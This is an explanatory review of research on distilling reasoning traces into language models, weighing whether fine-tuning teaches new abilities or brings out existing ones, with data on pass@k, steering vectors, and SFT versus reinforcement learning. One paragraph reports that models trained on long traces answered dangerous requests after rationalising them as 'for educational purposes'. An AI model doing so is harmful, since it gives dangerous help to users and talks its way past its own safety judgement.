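When 70% of the digits are replaced at random, the right digit appears 37% of the time, compared with 7% for each of the other nine. Training can still favour the right digit because it is the most common, although the errors around it make it harder to infer. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, so the right one is no more common than the others and accuracy collapses. The model can evidently tolerate a lot of noise, but the right content still has to be more common than any particular error.

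Besides disrupting checking and backtracking, shuffling also separates each calculation from the results it depends on, which would ruin a short solution too. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish the value of checking from that of ordinary step-by-step logic. Guha and colleagues came closer by cutting out the self-reflective passages, which made their student model much worse, but the cut removed 97% of the text. Together, the two results suggest that a student needs the reasoning that follows the word "wait" rather than the word itself.

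A student model can become very good at predicting a teacher's text without becoming equally good at solving problems, because it copies the teacher's bad strategies as well as its good ones. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared traces by a later version of DeepSeek-R1 with traces by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Training on the DeepSeek traces led to a much lower loss but worse scores on reasoning tests, because the students often got stuck exploring redundant lines of reasoning. Removing the most frequently branching traces raised scores by up to 5.1 points on AIME 2025.

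### Small updates and repeated attempts

Li and colleagues also use results from LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, to argue that long traces add little knowledge. LoRA worked about as well as full fine-tuning on 7,000 or 17,000 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, although earlier research had found that it falls well behind when a model has to acquire knowledge. The LoRA result is compatible with the finding that retraining the output layer alone is not enough for mathematics, since LoRA can also change earlier layers.

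For the other argument, the team measured the pass@k of several starting models on OlympiadBench, with up to 128 attempts per problem. After fine-tuning on 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the models did about as well in one attempt as they had in 2 to 16. Llama-3.1-8B had solved fewer than 10% of the problems in eight attempts and gained little from fine-tuning.

Elicitation would predict this. In a handful of attempts, the starting models could already solve about as many problems as the fine-tuned models solved in one, and those that solved few had little ability for the traces to bring out. But the comparison covers only the fine-tuned models' single-attempt scores, so it doesn't show whether they could also solve problems that the starting models would never have solved.

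### What pass@k shows about distilled models

Yue and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, for distilled models and models trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model had a clearly higher pass@k than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k they tested. On AIME 2024, however, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while its base model solved the same 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, while distillation can enable it to solve new ones.

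Lucky guesses are a bigger problem for pass@k than blind chance would suggest, because a model can pick a plausible number. To test for this, Yue and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer the AIME 2024 problems without any reasoning and removed those it occasionally got right. Only 18 problems remained, but the comparison between the base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning changed little. They also read the rare correct solutions to the hardest of these problems. For the base model, five of the six clear cases included at least one sound solution. They do not report a similar check for the distilled model.

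Failure is also hard to interpret. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, one can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/256) ≈ 1.2%

A model that solves a problem one time in a thousand would usually fail all 256 attempts. If it solved the problem regularly after fine-tuning, one could say that fine-tuning taught it a new ability or that it elicited one the model already had but very rarely showed.

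### New knowledge or better reasoning patterns

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* bases its case for new knowledge on an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

1. The team gave the base model 256 attempts at each of the 7,500 MATH training problems and discarded the problems it never solved.
2. QwQ-32B wrote eight solutions to each remaining problem.
3. The team fine-tuned the base model on up to four correct solutions per problem, on the assumption that these would teach reasoning patterns but no new knowledge.
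4. They compared the result with DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

With one attempt per problem, the team's own student model improved from 60% to 68% on MATH500, but the base model caught up when both had many attempts. DeepSeek's student model stayed ahead even with many attempts. On AIME 2025, it solved 70.0% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512.

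The two students also differed on the 18 MATH500 problems that the base model had solved only one to four times in 256 attempts. The team's student no longer solved seven of these at all, compared with two for DeepSeek's student.

These results do not establish the explanation in terms of knowledge, because step 1 discarded only about 210 of the 7,500 training problems. The base model had solved the other 97.2% at least once. The real difference between the two students is that one trained on at most 30,000 solutions to MATH problems and the other on 800,000 examples from a wider range, which could contain more strategies as well as more knowledge. The experiment is better evidence that the size and breadth of the training set affect which problems a student can solve at all.

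Another experiment in the same paper tested whether a model can improve by imitating itself. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct solutions raised its MATH500 score only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on correct solutions from a copy trained with reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.2%, almost as high as the copy's own. The copy's solutions were no longer than the base model's and contained fewer checking phrases, so neither length nor checking phrases can explain the gain.

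No outside teacher had shown that copy how to solve the problems. Reinforcement learning had only rewarded it for correct answers, so its better solutions must have come from what the base model could already do. Yet fine-tuning on the base model's own correct solutions did not have the same effect. Bringing out an ability may therefore require examples that the model would rarely produce on its own.

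### Steering a base model without training it

If the reasoning strategies already exist in a base model, it should be possible to switch them on without retraining. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, attempted this with steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the values inside a model as it processes text, which pushes its output in a particular direction. The method has three stages:

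1. **Sorting the steps.** The team collected about 430,000 sentences from the traces of reasoning models and had an algorithm group them by the models' internal activity. Between 10 and 20 groups described the sentences reasonably well, and a language model labelled each group by its function.
2. **Finding the vectors.** For each group, they searched for a vector that makes the base model more likely to continue with that kind of sentence. They also trained a general vector to capture what whole traces have in common, such as writing in the first person.
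3. **Steering.** The base model solved test problems while a reasoning model read along. At each token, a classifier used the reasoning model to detect which kind of step should come next, and the program added the matching vector. It tried several strengths and kept the token that the reasoning model considered most likely.

The team then calculated how much of the gap between the two models this method closed:

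share recovered = (steered − base) / (reasoning model − base)

In the 2025 version of the paper, the results on MATH500 were as follows:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Steered | Reasoning model's score | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek distilled, 32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek distilled, 14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
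| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | DeepSeek distilled, 8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |

The team closed 91% of the gap with QwQ-32B by steering only 12% of the tokens. They conclude that base models already have most of the reasoning mechanisms, and that post-training mainly teaches a model when to use them.

The model behind that best result was trained with reinforcement learning, while the other four reasoning models were trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. For those four, steering left between 42% and 96.5% of the gap open. The remainder could come from knowledge or methods that the models learned from the traces, or the vectors could be too crude to bring out everything the base model can do. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that the vectors are less precise in smaller models. On the easier GSM8K problems, however,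 steering recovered 56% of the gap for Llama-3.1 8B, so the method can work on that model.

The claim about timing also has limited support. In the experiment with QwQ-32B, the general vector alone raised the base model's score from 63.4% to 76.8%, almost two thirds of the total improvement. Adding the specific vectors at random moments brought the score to 77.8%, and adding them at the right moments brought it to 84.4%, so timing accounted for 6.6 of the 21 points gained. Much of the general vector's effect may come from making the base model answer in a suitable form.

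The reasoning model helped the steered model by choosing among the candidate tokens, and none of the control experiments removed this help. MATH500 is also a fairly easy test of whether an ability exists, since even the smaller Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of its problems at least once in 256 attempts when Yue and colleagues tested it. Steering can therefore make a strong base model much more reliable without retraining it, but these results provide little evidence about problems the base model never solves.

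### Does SFT only memorise?

A model that has learned only a format, or the answers to particular problems, should do badly when the task changes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) tested this on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, a visual navigation task. Models trained with reinforcement learning handled new rules and unfamiliar images, while models trained with SFT kept applying the rules they had learned. SFT still helped by stabilising the answer format, which reinforcement learning needed to work. On this account, the examples used in SFT teach a format, and the ability comes from reinforcement learning.

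Ren and colleagues point out that these experiments did not use long traces, and that a later study with a similar conclusion about mathematics trained only briefly. They reproduced the result by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,000 mathematics traces for one epoch. Mathematics improved a lot, but programming and science improved little and instruction following got worse. When they trained for eight epochs, scores on most of these tests recovered and rose above the base model's. LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, from 61.8% to 74.4%. Instruction following reached 68.9%, against the base model's 64.2%.

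LIMO had also improved at science after training only on mathematics. Researchers who stop training during the early phase, when answers are overlong, might miss such transfer. The student learned to write long answers before it learned to use the length well. Ren and colleagues found that it kept returning to unproductive approaches in the early phase, and that its later correct answers contained more self-checking.

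### Training on one subject and testing on another

The same team tested how far the subject of the traces matters. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,000 programming traces, and separately on traces for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target:

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% |
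| Mathematics | 66.0% | 55.1% |
| Programming | 60.3% | 66.9% |
| Countdown | 41.7% | 43.8% |

Training on programming traces raised AIME scores almost 90% as much as training on mathematics traces did. Countdown traces, which require only arithmetic, raised them just over half as much. Countdown traces cannot have taught the geometry or number theory that AIME demands, so the model must have known much of it already. This is some of the strongest evidence for elicitation, and it fits the idea that the traces mainly convey strategies. A model may also gain from learning to finish its answers, and this comparison does not distinguish that from better reasoning.

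The results differed for a weaker base model, InternLM2.5-20B. Mathematics traces raised its MATH500 score from 53.7% to 80.3%, but Countdown traces raised it only to 54.5%. This model evidently needed examples of mathematics, perhaps because they taught it methods it lacked, or perhaps because it could not apply strategies from a game to a different kind of problem.

Strategies can also transfer in harmful ways. After training on long traces, models answered dangerous requests after justifying them in their reasoning, for example by stating that the answer was "for educational purposes". Training on full traces reduced safety much more than training on write-ups of the same problems without the reasoning.

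### SFT and reinforcement learning with equal amounts of data

Comparisons between the two methods also often use unequal numbers of solutions. During reinforcement learning, a model generates and learns from a very large number of them, while an SFT set may contain only a few for each problem. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. When SFT used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning, it generalised much better than before. When the total number of generated solutions, correct or not, was also the same, SFT did as well as reinforcement learning, and it did better with solutions from a careful mix of sources.

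Hou and colleagues also had language models identify the method used in each solution. Larger sets included more of the rare methods, and these helped the student model with new problems. This could explain why scores keep rising after a model has learned the format and the common strategies, since larger sets add a few methods it has not yet practised.

Other work supports the view that SFT can generalise if the data are suitable. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that varied prompts and written-out reasoning were enough for ordinary SFT to generalise to much harder tasks. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that the poor generalisation in earlier studies may be due to unfavourable training conditions. The claim that SFT only memorises is therefore no longer convincing for long traces. But good transfer does not show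 whether the traces taught the student model a strategy or elicited one it already had, since it could apply either kind to a new subject.

### Which results favour elicitation and which favour learning

The results from programming and Countdown traces support elicitation most clearly, because those traces could not have taught most of the mathematics in the test. The results from traces with wrong answers also support it, as does the finding that the starting models could match their fine-tuned versions if given a few more attempts. The steering experiments support it too, but mainly for QwQ-32B. Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which had already been trained extensively in mathematics.

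The best evidence that examples can teach an ability is that DeepSeek's distilled models solve problems their base models miss in hundreds of attempts. The distilled models trained on 800,000 examples, far more than the LIMO and s1 teams used, so this finding does not contradict the evidence that small sets elicit an existing ability. InternLM needed mathematics traces, and steering left a large gap for Llama-3.1 8B. These results also suggest learning, but less directly, because a cruder method of elicitation might fail for other reasons.

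Several prominent results fit both the format and the ability accounts. Shuffling the steps in solutions would harm a model whether it is learning a new strategy or needs coherent examples to bring out one it already has. More examples could teach a model rare methods, or lead it to use them more often if it already has them. A base model's gain from imitating a copy of itself trained with reinforcement learning also fits both accounts, because the copy's solutions drew on the base model's own abilities but were better than those it normally wrote.
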